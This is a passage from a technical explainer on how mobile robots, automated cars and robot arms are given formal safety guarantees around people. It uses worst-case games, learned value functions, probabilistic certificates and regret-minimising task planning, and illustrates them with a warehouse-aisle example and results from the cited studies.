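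Both calculations ignore what happens after the robot stops, because a person can always walk into a stationary robot. Backing away only postpones the contact. If the robot retreats at 1.5 metres per second and the worker follows at 1.6, the worker closes a gap of 1.485 metres in about 15 seconds. If every contact counted as failure, no state would be safe, because the adversary could eventually force contact from any of them.

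For this reason, either failure must be defined as contact while the machine is moving, or the guarantee can cover only a limited time. Leung and colleagues, who studied two cars, avoided both restrictions by giving the cars the same limits on speed, power and steering, so that a pursuing car that started far enough away could never catch up.

### A filter that works with any planner

The value function doesn't account for delivering pallets. Engineers use it in a safety filter, which checks each action the robot's planner proposes. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, a last-resort filter. As long as V is positive, the filter passes the planner's action unchanged. When V reaches zero, the filter switches to the action with the highest value, often full braking or full steering. In the aisle, the robot drives as planned until the gap shrinks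 to 1.485 metres, then brakes.

The filter needs only the current state and the proposed action, so the planner can be a set of hand-written rules or a neural network that imitates human drivers. The slow part of the computation is finished before the robot starts work. In Leung and colleagues' system, the planner updated the car's route about three times a second, while the filter looked up stored values a hundred times a second.

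A sudden switch to full braking abandons the plan. Leung and colleagues noticed that several actions usually keep the machine safe, even near the edge of the unsafe set. When V falls to a small margin, their filter allows only actions for which min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) ≥ 0, meaning that V would not fall even against the adversary's best response. The controller then picks the allowed action that follows the plan most closely.

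They tested this filter on a full-size automated car. For safety, the human drove either a virtual car, using a joystick, or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled model. The two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes, averaging about 8 metres per second with the virtual car and 4 with the model. The human driver sometimes swerved blindly towards the automated car.

Without a filter, the automated car did nothing to restore the value when the other car cut in. With the last-resort filter, it braked hard and swerved well outside its lane. The newer filter was almost as safe as the last-resort filter and almost as smooth as driving with no filter. In a simulation, one controller assumed the other car would keep its current speed and heading, and it crashed when that car curved into its lane.

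V still dropped below zero with both filters, which should be impossible if the model is right. In one run it fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. At that point, a perfect adversary could have forced the cars to overlap by 30 centimetres. Leung and colleagues traced the error mainly to the steering. Their model let the automated car change its steering angle instantly, but the real car took about two seconds to turn its wheels from one limit to the other.

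A larger safety margin would not have solved the problem. Two cars driving normally side by side already had a value of about 0.5, so a margin above that would have prevented the lane swap even with a considerate driver.

Signed distance, like the crossing table, does not distinguish a scrape from a violent crash. Leung and colleagues suggest scoring collision states by kinetic energy or another measure of severity, so that a machine that cannot rule out a collision would steer towards a milder one.

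### Replacing the grid with a trained adversary

Leung and colleagues stored V on a grid of about ten million points covering seven state variables, and the computation took about 70 hours. Each added variable multiplies the work, so with nine points for an eighth variable, the same computer would have needed at least 26 days. A four-legged robot with 36 state variables would need more than 10³⁴ points. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit for such methods at five or six variables.

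A neural network can approximate V without a grid by learning from simulated games. MAGICS trains three networks together. One controls the robot, one controls the adversary, and the third, called the critic, estimates the value of each state using a version of the one-step rule above. Training adjusts the robot's network to choose actions that raise the critic's estimate and the adversary's network to choose actions that lower it.

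This kind of training can cycle without settling, because each player keeps adapting to the other's latest strategy. In MAGICS, the adversary learns faster than the robot, and the critic's updates account for how both players will respond to them. Wang and colleagues prove that this training settles at an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one.

In a simulated task of balancing a pendulum while an adversary pushed it, the controller from MAGICS won between 67% and 79% of its games, depending on the adversary. A controller from ordinary adversarial training won between 53% and 60%. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a stronger underlying learning algorithm, the advantage shrank to about five percentage points or less.

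The researchers also trained a four-legged robot to stay upright against simulated tugs of up to 50 newtons. When a person pulled the real robot from different angles, it stayed upright for the full 25 seconds, under forces that peaked above 120 newtons. A robot trained with the best earlier method fell under a weaker pull. This was a single demonstration, and the person was trying to topple the robot, not to collide with it.

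A robot can also check its learned strategy while it is running. In *Gameplay Filters* (2024), Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues have the robot simulate a short match before it acts, in which it takes the proposed action and then switches to its safe fallback strategy while the learned adversary attacks. If the robot loses the match, the filter rejects the action. This catches some errors in the estimated values, but its reliability depends on the quality of the simulator and the adversary.

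The method Feng and colleagues published in 2026 removes another source of error. Many earlier methods need the slopes of V, which neural networks often approximate badly. The newer method instead simulates the highest and lowest setting of each control and compares the values of the resulting states. It learns the last stretch of the encounter first, freezes the result, and uses it to learn the stretch before.

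In one benchmark, a robot must avoid a person. The robot can change its speed, while the person moves at constant speed but can turn up to twice as sharply as the robot. In 20,000 simulated encounters, the learned value function wrongly classed 206 starting states as safe, or about 1%. A conventional grid solver made this error 1,569 times, or almost 8%, although the problem has only four state variables. The grid solver did poorly where the value changes abruptly between neighbouring states. The learned method was slightly more cautious and wrongly classed 35 safe states as unsafe, compared with 10 for the grid solver.

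The comparison is less decisive than it appears from these numbers. Feng and colleagues tested each value function against the strategies derived from it, including the adversary's. If that adversary was weak, it would have exposed few errors. The simulated person also moves like a small vehicle that cannot stop or step sideways.

Learning also changes the guarantee a designer can give. An exact solution covers every state and everything the adversary could do. Feng and colleagues instead certify statistically that at most 1% of the states in a given set lead to a violation, with a one-in-ten-billion chance that the certificate is wrong. For a simulated quadrotor that had to fly through a gate, the certified set contained 3.65% of all states, which was nearly all of those the network had classed as safe. Most of the other states gave the quadrotor no chance of success.

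The 1% failure rate applies to randomly drawn states and the learned strategies. Real encounters do not start from random states, and a determined opponent could look for states where the robot fails. The failure rate in practice could therefore be well above 1%, or well below it if people rarely create those states.

The gain in scale is still large. Feng and colleagues also trained a filter for small racing cars that takes an overhead image of more than 16,000 pixels as input, a problem that a grid could not represent. With the filter, the simulated cars completed 50 test runs without hitting the edge of the track, whereas they crashed in about half of the runs without it. However, these cars had only walls to avoid.

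### The price of assuming the worst

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it makes machines too cautious. If the worker in the aisle is standing still, the robot needs 0.525 metres to stop but starts braking at 1.485 metres, almost three times as far away. It also has to slow down to pass a worker, even one who is facing a shelf and has no intention of moving. At a distance of half a metre, the worker could step into the robot's path in about 0.31 seconds, and the robot can stop that quickly only from 0.64 metres per second or less. People may also learn to take advantage of a machine that always gives way.

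Leung and colleagues saw the same problem with cars. Even with a margin of only 0.05, the automated car could swerve out of its lane because the other car was slightly off-centre in its own. They attribute this to their model, which let the other car change the curvature of its path instantly. They chose that assumption as a precaution and to save state variables. A more realistic model would reduce this kind of caution, but it would need a larger grid.

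In dense traffic, planning for the worst can leave the machine with no safe action. Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020), in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, give the example of a car on a highway with other cars on every side. If all of them try to hit it, it cannot avoid a collision, so a worst-case filter would treat this everyday situation as unsafe whatever the car does. They propose giving the planner, as well as the filter, access to the value function so that the car can avoid being boxed in. This reduces the number of emergencies, but in heavy traffic a car cannot always avoid being surrounded.

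Oh and colleagues address a different complaint, that filters intervene too abruptly. They studied shared control, in which a person drives and the filter corrects the driver's actions. Their filter limits how much of the remaining safety value a single step can use up:

V(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · V(current state)

If α is 0.1 and the value is 0.5, the filter rules out any action that would reduce the value below 0.45 in one step. It then picks the permitted action closest to the driver's own. This filter starts correcting earlier than a last-resort filter, but its corrections are smaller.

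In a study with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator, this filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with unassisted driving, without making drivers feel less comfortable or less in control. Drivers felt more comfortable and more in control with it than with a conventional filter, and it was at least as robust. These opinions came from people whose own driving the filter was correcting. A worker beside a mobile robot might also prefer gentle braking, but gentler braking does not shorten the distance the robot has to keep.

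Wu and colleagues answer the objection that a filter makes a robot easy to beat. They consider a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. They prove that if two players with perfect filters reach a Nash equilibrium, the players' filtered behaviour is also an equilibrium of the original game without filters, as long as both players are restricted to safe strategies. If either player could gain by switching to another safe strategy, the filter would have allowed it, so the players would not have been at equilibrium with the filters.

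The theorem supports training a robot with its filter already in place, as Wu and colleagues did for the touchdown games, so it learns to compete within the filter's limits. But real filters are imperfect, and the theorem doesn't cover an opponent willing to risk a collision.

The theorem also compares the robot only with others that are equally cautious. A warehouse robot could be the best of all robots that guard against every possible movement and still be too slow to be useful. To shorten the gap without changing the robot, the designer has to assume a more limited adversary. If the model capped the worker's speed at 0.8 metres per second, the safe gap in the aisle would fall from 1.485 metres to 1.005, but the guarantee would no longer cover a worker walking at normal speed.

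## Deciding which human actions the machine must guard against

Lowering the worker's assumed top speed from 1.6 to 0.8 metres per second cuts the safe gap from 1.485 metres to 1.005, so the robot in the aisle can brake less often and pass closer to people. But a worker who approaches at 1.6 metres per second can reach the robot while it is still moving at about 0.73 metres per second.

In every worst-case model, the guarantee holds only while the person acts within the strategy set the model assigns them. Enlarging that set strengthens the guarantee but makes the machine hesitate more often and leaves it less free to do its task.

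The most cautious choice is to guard against every action within the person's physical limits, such as top speed and turning rate, as in the avoidance games above. This set of actions stays the same however the person behaves. Even then, the safety guarantee fails if the designer sets the limits too low.

### Assuming that people avoid accidents when they can

Most people who see a robot coming do not walk into it. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) use this idea to build a guarantee they call safety modulo fault. The designer supplies a backup action for the robot, such as braking in a straight line, and a set of backup actions for the person, such as braking at or above some minimum rate while steering within certain limits.

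The model then assumes that the person puts avoiding a collision above everything else and takes into account that the robot may brake. If the person still cannot be sure of avoiding a collision, they take one of the backup actions. Otherwise, they may do anything. "Fault" refers to behaviour outside these assumptions, and Inala and colleagues stress that it does not mean the person is to blame for an accident.

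Before each planned action, the robot's filter checks what would happen if the robot took it and then braked, while the person used any mixture of backup actions. It calculates a range that contains every position, speed and heading the robot and person could reach. If none of these states is a collision and both end up at rest, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it brakes. Each action that passes the check leaves a safe way to stop, so a robot that starts from a safe standstill never collides with a person who satisfies the assumptions.

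Suppose a worker in danger in the aisle slows by at least 2 metres per second squared. From 1.6 metres per second, the worker stops within 0.64 metres. Adding the robot's own stopping distance of 0.525 metres makes the safe gap 1.165 metres. This guarantee has no time limit and also rules out contact with a stationary robot, which no robot can prevent if the worker is an adversary. But if the worker keeps walking, the robot may still be moving at about 0.5 metres per second when they meet.

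Inala and colleagues tested the filter in simulated merging, crossing and left-turn tasks, on a robot car whose own controller ignored people. With simulated humans, and 100 runs for each result, the filtered car never collided. It also reached its goal sooner than a planner that assumed people would keep their current velocity. Eighteen volunteers then controlled the human by keyboard. They were told to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot.

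Some of the filtered car's runs with volunteers were unsafe, and the slower planner did somewhat better. The researchers had used simulated humans to tune the backup actions to be as aggressive as possible, and they suggest more cautious settings for real people. The theorem covers only people who brake as assumed, so these failures don't contradict it.

### Estimating how the person is behaving

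A machine can also adjust the set during the encounter. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) does this for a car that has to merge with a human driver. The software uses payoffs learned from recorded traffic to solve two leader-follower games, one with the driver as leader and one with the driver as follower. It assigns each path the driver might take a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the driver's total reward for that path. A high β means the driver nearly always chooses the paths with the highest reward, and a β near zero makes all paths almost equally likely.

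After each observation, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the two roles and of three possible values of β. The software discards paths with a probability of 0.001 or less. The lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate in the remaining paths become the driver's limits in the zero-sum avoidance game. If the driver slows to let the car in, the limits narrow. If the driver's behavior doesn't fit the model, low values of β become more probable, the software discards fewer paths, and the limits widen towards the full physical range.

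The researchers simulated 20 roundabout encounters for each type of driver. With drivers who followed the model, the safety controller took over for an average of 4.7 time steps, compared with 23.3 when the filter used physical limits alone. With distracted drivers who ignored the car, the two filters intervened for almost the same time (41.7 and 42.1 time steps). No run ended in a collision, though 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

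In further tests, a version of the method that always relied on the game model collided in 25% of its encounters with distracted drivers. Another version kept the confidence estimate but assumed that drivers ignore the robot. It never collided, but it intervened about as often as the filter with physical limits, because its model fitted badly whenever a driver reacted to the robot.

The method can still respond too late. Suppose the robot in the aisle is guarding against walking speeds of up to 0.8 metres per second, and a worker 1.1 metres away speeds up to 1.6. Even if the software raises the limit at once, the robot now needs 1.485 metres of separation and is 0.385 metres too close.

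Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2023), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, estimate only whether a pedestrian is taking any account of a self-driving car. Their model pedestrian weighs a penalty for being far from the goal against a penalty for being close to the car. The second penalty is included when the pedestrian's danger awareness coefficient is 1 and removed when it is 0.

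The argument for dividing pedestrians into careful and "unconcerned" uses level-k reasoning, in which each player assumes that the others think one step less far ahead. A level-0 pedestrian ignores the car. A level-1 pedestrian expects the car to ignore them, so they are careful. A level-2 pedestrian expects the car to be careful, so they walk on. Higher levels repeat the pattern. An "unconcerned" pedestrian may therefore have missed the car, or may have seen it and expect it to stop.

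The car infers the coefficient from the pedestrian's movements. Its model gives equal weight to deliberate behaviour and to a random choice among five speeds. Suppose that, when acting deliberately, a concerned pedestrian stops and an unconcerned one keeps walking. With the random choice included, a concerned pedestrian stops with a probability of about 0.6 and an unconcerned one with a probability of about 0.1. If the car starts with even odds, seeing the pedestrian stop once raises the probability of concern to 86%, and a second such observation raises it to 97%.

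The car predicts the pedestrian's position several steps ahead and chooses a plan that keeps the estimated chance of collision to at most 10% at each step. When this limit restricts its plan, the car also turns on a warning signal. A pedestrian who reacts becomes safer and shows that they have noticed the car.

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues simulated 1,000 pedestrians. Half were concerned from the start, a quarter ignored the car throughout, and a quarter had not noticed it but would respond to a warning. The warning signal reduced slowdowns by about 90% and full stops by about 70%. The comparison does not count collisions, so these results measure only efficiency. A 10% cap would be far too loose for a real street if the estimates were accurate.

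### When the machine knows every possible opponent

Sometimes a designer can list every strategy an opponent might follow. *Playing Against a Partially-Known Opponent* (Asta and Avni, 2026) gives the example of adding a second delivery robot to a warehouse. The owner knows that the first robot takes a shortest route to its target package, but not which package is the target.

One model is a turn-based game on a graph. The opponent follows one strategy from a list of k, and the machine rules out those that do not fit the moves it sees. The machine has a winning strategy if it can complete its task whichever strategy the opponent follows. Sometimes it has to gather information first. In one example, each of the two direct routes to the target fails against one of two possible opponents. The machine therefore makes a detour that forces the opponent to reveal its strategy, returns to the start,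 and takes the route that works against that opponent.

Asta and Avni prove that, once the machine's own strategy is fixed, at most 2k − 1 of the 2ᵏ possible lists of remaining strategies can occur, because every revealing move splits the current list into separate parts. For 20 strategies, that is at most 39 lists out of more than a million. A computer can therefore check a proposed machine strategy quickly.

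Finding a winning strategy is harder. Asta and Avni prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list. A typical condition is "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₃ is true". In the matching game, the machine chooses the values one at a time, and each condition corresponds to one opponent strategy, which loses if the machine's choices satisfy that condition. The machine can therefore beat every opponent exactly when one set of values satisfies every condition.

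If the designer also knows how often the opponent uses each strategy, an optimisation program can find the machine strategy with the best chance of success. In one example, the opponent is red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/3 and green with probability 1/6. The machine can identify a blue opponent but cannot tell red from green, so it treats any opponent that is not blue as red and succeeds with probability 5/6.

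The guarantee for a known list covers every strategy on the list but no others. This works better when the other agent is a robot than when it is a person, because a person may take any of several routes to the same place. Allowing for several routes makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is even harder.

### Making the machine's learning part of the game

People can change their minds, so a machine should not permanently rule out possibilities. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each possibility a probability. In its main example, a self-driving car meets someone crossing the road who is either a pedestrian, moving at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, or a Segway rider, moving at up to 8 metres per second in one direction. The car's belief, b, is the current probability of each type. The person's strategy set includes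 the actions of every type whose probability is at least 20%.

The filter from Tian and colleagues plans as though its current set will stay the same. Hu and colleagues instead make the belief part of the state. Without the requirement that the car reach its destination, their rule is

V(x, b) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_{d ∈ D(x, b)} V(x′, b′) }

As before, ℓ(x) measures the distance from failure, and x′ is the next physical state. D(x, b) is the set of actions that the model currently allows the person, and b′ is the car's belief after it observes the person's action d. The computer therefore plans for how the car's belief will change and how that will change the set of allowed actions.

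The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, which requires the person's next action to always fit at least one type whose probability is already 20% or more. In practice, this means people must give some sign of what they are about to do.

A sign that a person is about to move helps even if it comes very late. Suppose that a worker standing in the aisle always turns towards the robot at least 0.3 seconds before starting to walk, and that the robot starts its 0.6-second stopping routine as soon as it detects the turn. The worker then has 0.3 seconds to approach before the robot stops, and at a top speed of 1.6 metres per second covers at most 0.48 metres. The safe gap is 1.005 metres, the same as if the designer had assumed half that top speed, but it protects a worker who walks at the full speed. The gap no longer guarantees safety if the worker sets off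 without turning.

The worst-case person in this game can also mislead the estimator. Movements that either type might make reveal little about which type the person is, so the person can use them to stay ambiguous until the car is close and then exploit the uncertainty. In one simulation, the person alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements. The car turned left to provoke a response that revealed the person was a pedestrian, then turned right and passed safely in front. A real person can produce the same ambiguous evidence without intending to deceive, for example by hesitating at the kerb while looking at a phone.

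Planning for such behaviour removes some states from the safe set and adds others, compared with a filter that treats its current belief as permanent. The belief game removes states in which an apparent pedestrian could turn out to be a Segway rider when it is too late for the car to escape. It adds states in which the car cannot yet handle both types but will be able to tell them apart in time.

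Hu and colleagues first solved a small version on a grid and simulated 1,000 crossings. The belief-game strategy had no failures and took 4.73 seconds on average. Guarding against both types throughout was equally safe but took 6.27 seconds. Trusting the most likely type took 4.49 seconds and failed in 11% of trials.

The full example has 18 state variables, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the solution. The table gives failure rates over 1,000 trials, where a failure is either a collision or leaving the road.

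| Car's strategy | Adversary who obeys the inference hypothesis | Adversary free to break it | Person walking to a goal, with some randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the likeliest type | 40.7% | 62.5% | 10.3% |
| Ignore types that are currently unlikely | 31.2% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Guard against every type | 22.3% | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Belief game | 5.7% | 36.4% | 0.5% |

The belief game did best except against the adversary who could break the hypothesis, where it failed more than four times as often as the strategy that guarded against every type. But that strategy was hardly usable, since it failed or ran out of time in more than half of the trials with goal-directed people and in over 80% of those with adversaries. Its 22.3% failure rate also shows how much protection a learned approximation can lose, because the exact solution to the smaller problem had no failures.

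*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) also makes the person's strategy set depend on the robot's own plan. In its simulation, a robot arm and a human arm reach for mugs and bottles on a table, and the human usually picks a different kind of object from the robot. Predictions that accounted for the robot's plan narrowed the human's range of action from a possible 20 units to about 8, while predictions that did not narrowed it to about 12.5.

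Over 1,000 trials, this robot took 1.9 seconds on average and collided in 1.9%. A robot that guarded against everything the human arm could physically do took 2.6 seconds and collided in 1.4%, a difference in collisions small enough to be chance. Collisions rose to 3.8% when the human always went for the object the robot seemed to want. The first robot saves time by expecting people to move out of its way, and Pandya and colleagues had programmed the simulated people to do so.

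### Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Methods based on physical limits, safety modulo fault, a known list or an exactly solved belief game all protect against every action in the person's strategy set. Statistical calibration instead measures how wrong a machine's predictions tend to be and adds enough margin to cover most of the errors.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) starts with a filter that limits how quickly a robot may approach the edge of the safe region. The filter computes a safety score from a prediction of the person's next action. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues compared this score with the correct one in simulated encounters, where the true action is known. For a margin λ, the excess error is max(0, |correct score − predicted score| − λ). The researchers chose the smallest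 λ that kept the average excess error, with a small correction for sample size, at or below 0.01. A neural network then learned to choose λ for each situation, so the robot is more careful around people who are hard to predict.

By Markov's inequality, if the average excess error is at most α, the chance that the excess error exceeds α/γ is at most γ. A robot that adds α/γ to its margin therefore stays safe over the next time step with probability at least 1 − γ, as long as new encounters resemble the calibration data. The full theorem includes an extra term for gradual changes in the data.

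The researchers ran 100 head-on meetings with one simulated person and 500 trips through simulated crowds based on recordings of real pedestrians.

| Filter | Collisions, one person | Reached goal, one person | Collisions, crowd | Reached goal, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction errors | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adaptive margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

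The adaptive margin gives a much better balance, but Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that it missed their 99% safety target, which they attribute to errors in the network that chooses λ. The pedestrian recordings also contained no robots, so the crowd model could not learn how people react to one.

Even a robot that met the target could fail often, because the theorem covers only one time step at a time. The head-on meetings lasted up to 80 steps. If each step were safe with 99% probability, independently of the others, only about 45% of 80-step meetings would be safe throughout.

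In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) instead certifies whole encounters of up to ten seconds. The test again uses the car that cannot tell a pedestrian from a Segway rider, this time equipped with the learned belief-game filter. In 20,000 simulated encounters with a deceptive adversary, the car failed 438 times. This result certifies that at least 97.34% of encounters are safe, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the certificate is wrong. In 338 of the failures, the person had acted outside the set of actions the car had inferred.

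Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from an encounter's starting state, whether the car's inference would be reliable. It rejected about 5% of starting states. In 20,000 new encounters from the remaining states, failures fell to 107 and the certified safety level rose to 99.21%. In the rejected states, the car must use a more cautious filter or hand over control.

This makes the belief game more trustworthy, but the certificate applies to one fixed adversary. Hu argues that less aggressive people should usually cause fewer failures, which is plausible but not part of the proof. The proof also assumes that the filter's actions do not change the overall pattern of encounters, but people react to what a car does.

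### A running child and a falling worker

All these methods have difficulty with a child who runs towards the machine at 3 metres per second and a standing worker who faints and falls towards it. A rough model of the fall is a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall that tips over at its base. The top of the pole reaches a horizontal speed of about 2.7 metres per second, well above the 1.6 that the robot in the aisle allows for.

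| How the designer chose the set | Running child | Falling worker |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits for walking | Too fast for the set | Too fast for the set |
| Safety modulo fault | Outside the set unless the child brakes in time | Outside the set, since a falling person cannot brake |
| Limits that widen after surprising behaviour | May widen too late | Has very little time to widen |
| Danger awareness | Counts as unconcerned if the child does not recognise the danger | Appears only as random movement, if at all |
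| Known list of strategies | Covered only if listed | Covered only if listed |
| Belief game | Covered if "child" is one of the types and becomes likely enough in time | Breaks the inference hypothesis if the fall comes without warning |
| Statistical calibration | Counts only as often as such children appear in the data | Counts only as often as falls appear in the data |

The last row matters because a stated probability is an average over encounters. Suppose one crossing in 200 involves a running child. A machine that failed in all of those crossings and no others would still be safe in 99.5% of crossings and would meet a 99% target.

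A designer can widen the physical limits to include both cases. For the robot in the aisle, covering the fall would raise the safe gap from 1.485 metres to about 1.78 metres, and covering the child would raise it to 2.325 metres.

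## Task games: guaranteed completion and least regret

The robot in the aisle only had to get past the worker, but a robot arm at a shared workbench may have to complete many steps in the right order, and a person who reaches across the bench can undo any of them. Engineers model this as a game on a graph and ask whether the robot can finish the task no matter what the person does, and how much energy it would use. The payoff here is the energy the robot uses, so lower is better.

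In *Let's Collaborate*, Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian (2022) study a robot arm that has to build an arch from two supports and a green block on top. It can build on the side of the table near a person, who can move any block there, or on the far side, which the person can't reach but where each action takes more energy.

### From a workbench to a graph

Each state in the graph records where every block is, what the gripper is doing and whose turn it is. The edges are actions, such as the robot picking up a block or the person moving one. The robot's actions use its energy, while the person's actions use none of it. The person can also do nothing on their turn.

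Real people don't wait for their turn, but Muvvala and colleagues assume that people act faster than the robot, so that a person's moves fit between two robot actions. The graph also leaves out speed and force. It can show that the arm moved a block, but not how hard the arm would have hit a hand on the way, so a safety filter or force limit still has to protect the person during each movement.

### Writing the task as a formula

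The designer writes the task in linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf. A trace lists which basic statements, such as "the green block is on top", are true at each step. LTLf combines these statements with "and", "not" and a few operators about time. Fp means that p is true at some step, Gp that p is true at every step, and Xp that p is true at the next step. The expression p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true. The arch task is

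F(green_top ∧ support₁ ∧ support₂) ∧ G(¬(support₁ ∧ support₂) → ¬green_top)

The first half requires the arch to be finished at some point, and the second half forbids the green block from being on top while either support is missing.

Designers can write safety rules in the same language. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives "the robot is at a safe distance from a human" as an example of a basic statement. As in the aisle, the robot can't guarantee that this is always true. The rule G(hand_near → X ¬moving) is more realistic because it only requires that whenever a hand is near, the arm is not moving one step later.

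A computer then translates the formula into an automaton, a small diagram that tracks progress as the trace unfolds. The arch needs only three states: unfinished, complete and rule broken. The computer combines the automaton with the workbench graph, so each state of the new game contains an arrangement of the blocks and the progress so far. The robot must reach a state marked "complete". In the robot-arm trials, the combined game for the arch had 48,843 states.

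### Working backwards from the goal

To find out whether the robot can always finish, the computer starts with the set of completed states. It adds every state where it is the robot's turn and at least one action leads into the set, and every state where it is the person's turn and every action leads into the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to add. If the final set contains the starting state, the robot has a winning strategy, which is to keep choosing actions that lead towards the completed states.

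Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, write the rule for a game in which each round combines an action Y by the robot and an action X by its surroundings:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ {q : there is a Y such that, for every X, δ(q, X, Y) is in Wᵢ}

Here Wᵢ is the set after i rounds of the calculation, q is a state, and δ gives the next state.

A similar calculation finds the cheapest guarantee. Let C(s) be the energy the robot still needs from state s in the worst case. The computer sets C to zero in completed states and to infinity everywhere else, then updates it repeatedly:

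- on the robot's turn, C(s) = min over actions of (energy cost + C(next state))
- on the person's turn, C(s) = max over actions of C(next state)

Muvvala and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified arch game. Building near the person costs 1 unit if the person helps and 7 if the person interferes. Building away from the person costs 5 either way. The worst-case cost is therefore 7 near the person and 5 away, so the robot builds away, even when the person would gladly have helped. Muvvala and colleagues call this behavior "unfriendly".

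### Choosing the smallest regret

Regret is the extra cost the robot paid compared with its best reply to what the person in fact did. If σ is the robot's strategy, τ is the person's strategy and Val is the total energy cost, then

regret(σ, τ) = Val(σ, τ) − min over σ′ of Val(σ′, τ)

The second term is the lowest cost the robot could have achieved against the same person. The robot then picks the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret over everything the person might do.

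| Robot builds | Cost if person helps | Cost if person interferes | Regret if person helps | Regret if person interferes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Away | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

"Near" is now the better choice. The robot wastes at most 2 units by giving the person a chance to help, but it could waste 4 by refusing.

In a table this small, the rule gives the same answer as assuming that help and interference are equally likely. "Near" would then use 4 units of energy on average, compared with 5 for "away". If "away" used only 3.5 units, both methods would choose it. If the person interferes with probability p, "near" uses 1 + 6p units on average, which exceeds 5 once p is above two-thirds. The rule would still choose "near" in that case, because it works without data about the person and can't take any into account. The table also counts only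 the robot's energy, so it ignores any extra risk of contact from working within the person's reach.

If a player has a winning strategy, meaning one that always completes the task, then any strategy with the least regret also always completes it. Filiot, Le Gall and Raskin (2010), in *Iterated Regret Minimization in Game Graphs*, assign an infinite penalty to never reaching the goal and prove that a player can keep regret finite exactly when that player has a winning strategy. When none exists, every strategy has infinite regret, so regret can't be used to choose between them. This is one reason for using admissible strategies instead.

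The designer also sets an energy budget. With a budget of 7, the robot in the table can build near the person. With a budget of 6 it can't, because interference would push its energy use over the limit. With a budget below 5 it has no winning strategy.

Muvvala and colleagues adapt the algorithm of Filiot and colleagues, which has three steps:

1. Unfold the game up to the budget. The computer makes separate copies of each state for different amounts of energy already spent. In the small arch game, the paths end at costs of 1 or 7 for "near" and 5 for "away".
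2. Compute the best alternatives. For each robot action, the computer finds the lowest total cost the robot could have reached by acting differently at that point, assuming that the person would then have helped. The best alternative is 5 for "near" and 1 for "away".
3. Propagate the values back. The computer compares the cost at the end of each path with the best alternative along it. It then works backwards, taking the largest regret on the person's turns and the smallest on the robot's. This gives 2 for "near" and 4 for "away".

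The second step assumes that the person would have helped on the path the robot rejected, because nobody observes what would have happened there and a helpful person gives the largest possible regret.

The unfolding is necessary because the best action can depend on how the robot reached its current state. In an example from Filiot and colleagues, a player chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 0 or 4, depending on the opponent. If this choice is considered alone, the largest regret is 1 for the gamble and 3 for the certain cost. But if the player has already passed up another branch that might have cost 0, the gamble's largest regret rises to 4, and the certain cost becomes the better choice. A strategy based only on the current positions of the blocks can't distinguish these two cases.

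### The robot-arm trials

Muvvala and colleagues ran their strategies on a Franka Emika Panda robot arm. Each action used 1 unit near the person and 3 units away from them. The robot had a budget of 10 units to build an arch, and building away from the person from the start would have used 4. It began near the person, who moved one of the supports away. The robot then switched to the far side and finished there, using 6 units in total. Trying to cooperate therefore used 2 extra units but stayed within the budget.

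In a second task, the robot had to line up three blocks in a set order with a budget of 20 units. Finishing away from the person would have used 12 units, compared with 2 near a cooperative person. The person interfered at first, so the robot moved to the far side. When a later move by the person made cooperation possible again, the robot cooperated and finished the task.

These demonstrations confirm that a real robot can carry out the strategy and adapt when the person's behaviour changes. They don't measure how often people would help, which determines whether the robot saves energy over many tasks.

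Computing the strategies also takes a lot of time and memory. For the arch task, raising the budget from 10 to 18 units increased the computing time from 405 to 898 seconds and the memory from about 6 to 22 gigabytes. A larger budget allows longer histories, so the graph used in the final step grew from about 2.2 million states to 10.5 million.

### Solving larger games

In *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks*, Muvvala and Lahijanian (2023) save memory by processing many states at once. They describe states with yes-or-no variables and store sets of them in decision diagrams, which work like compact flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. One short diagram can represent every state in which a particular block is in a particular place, however the other blocks are arranged.

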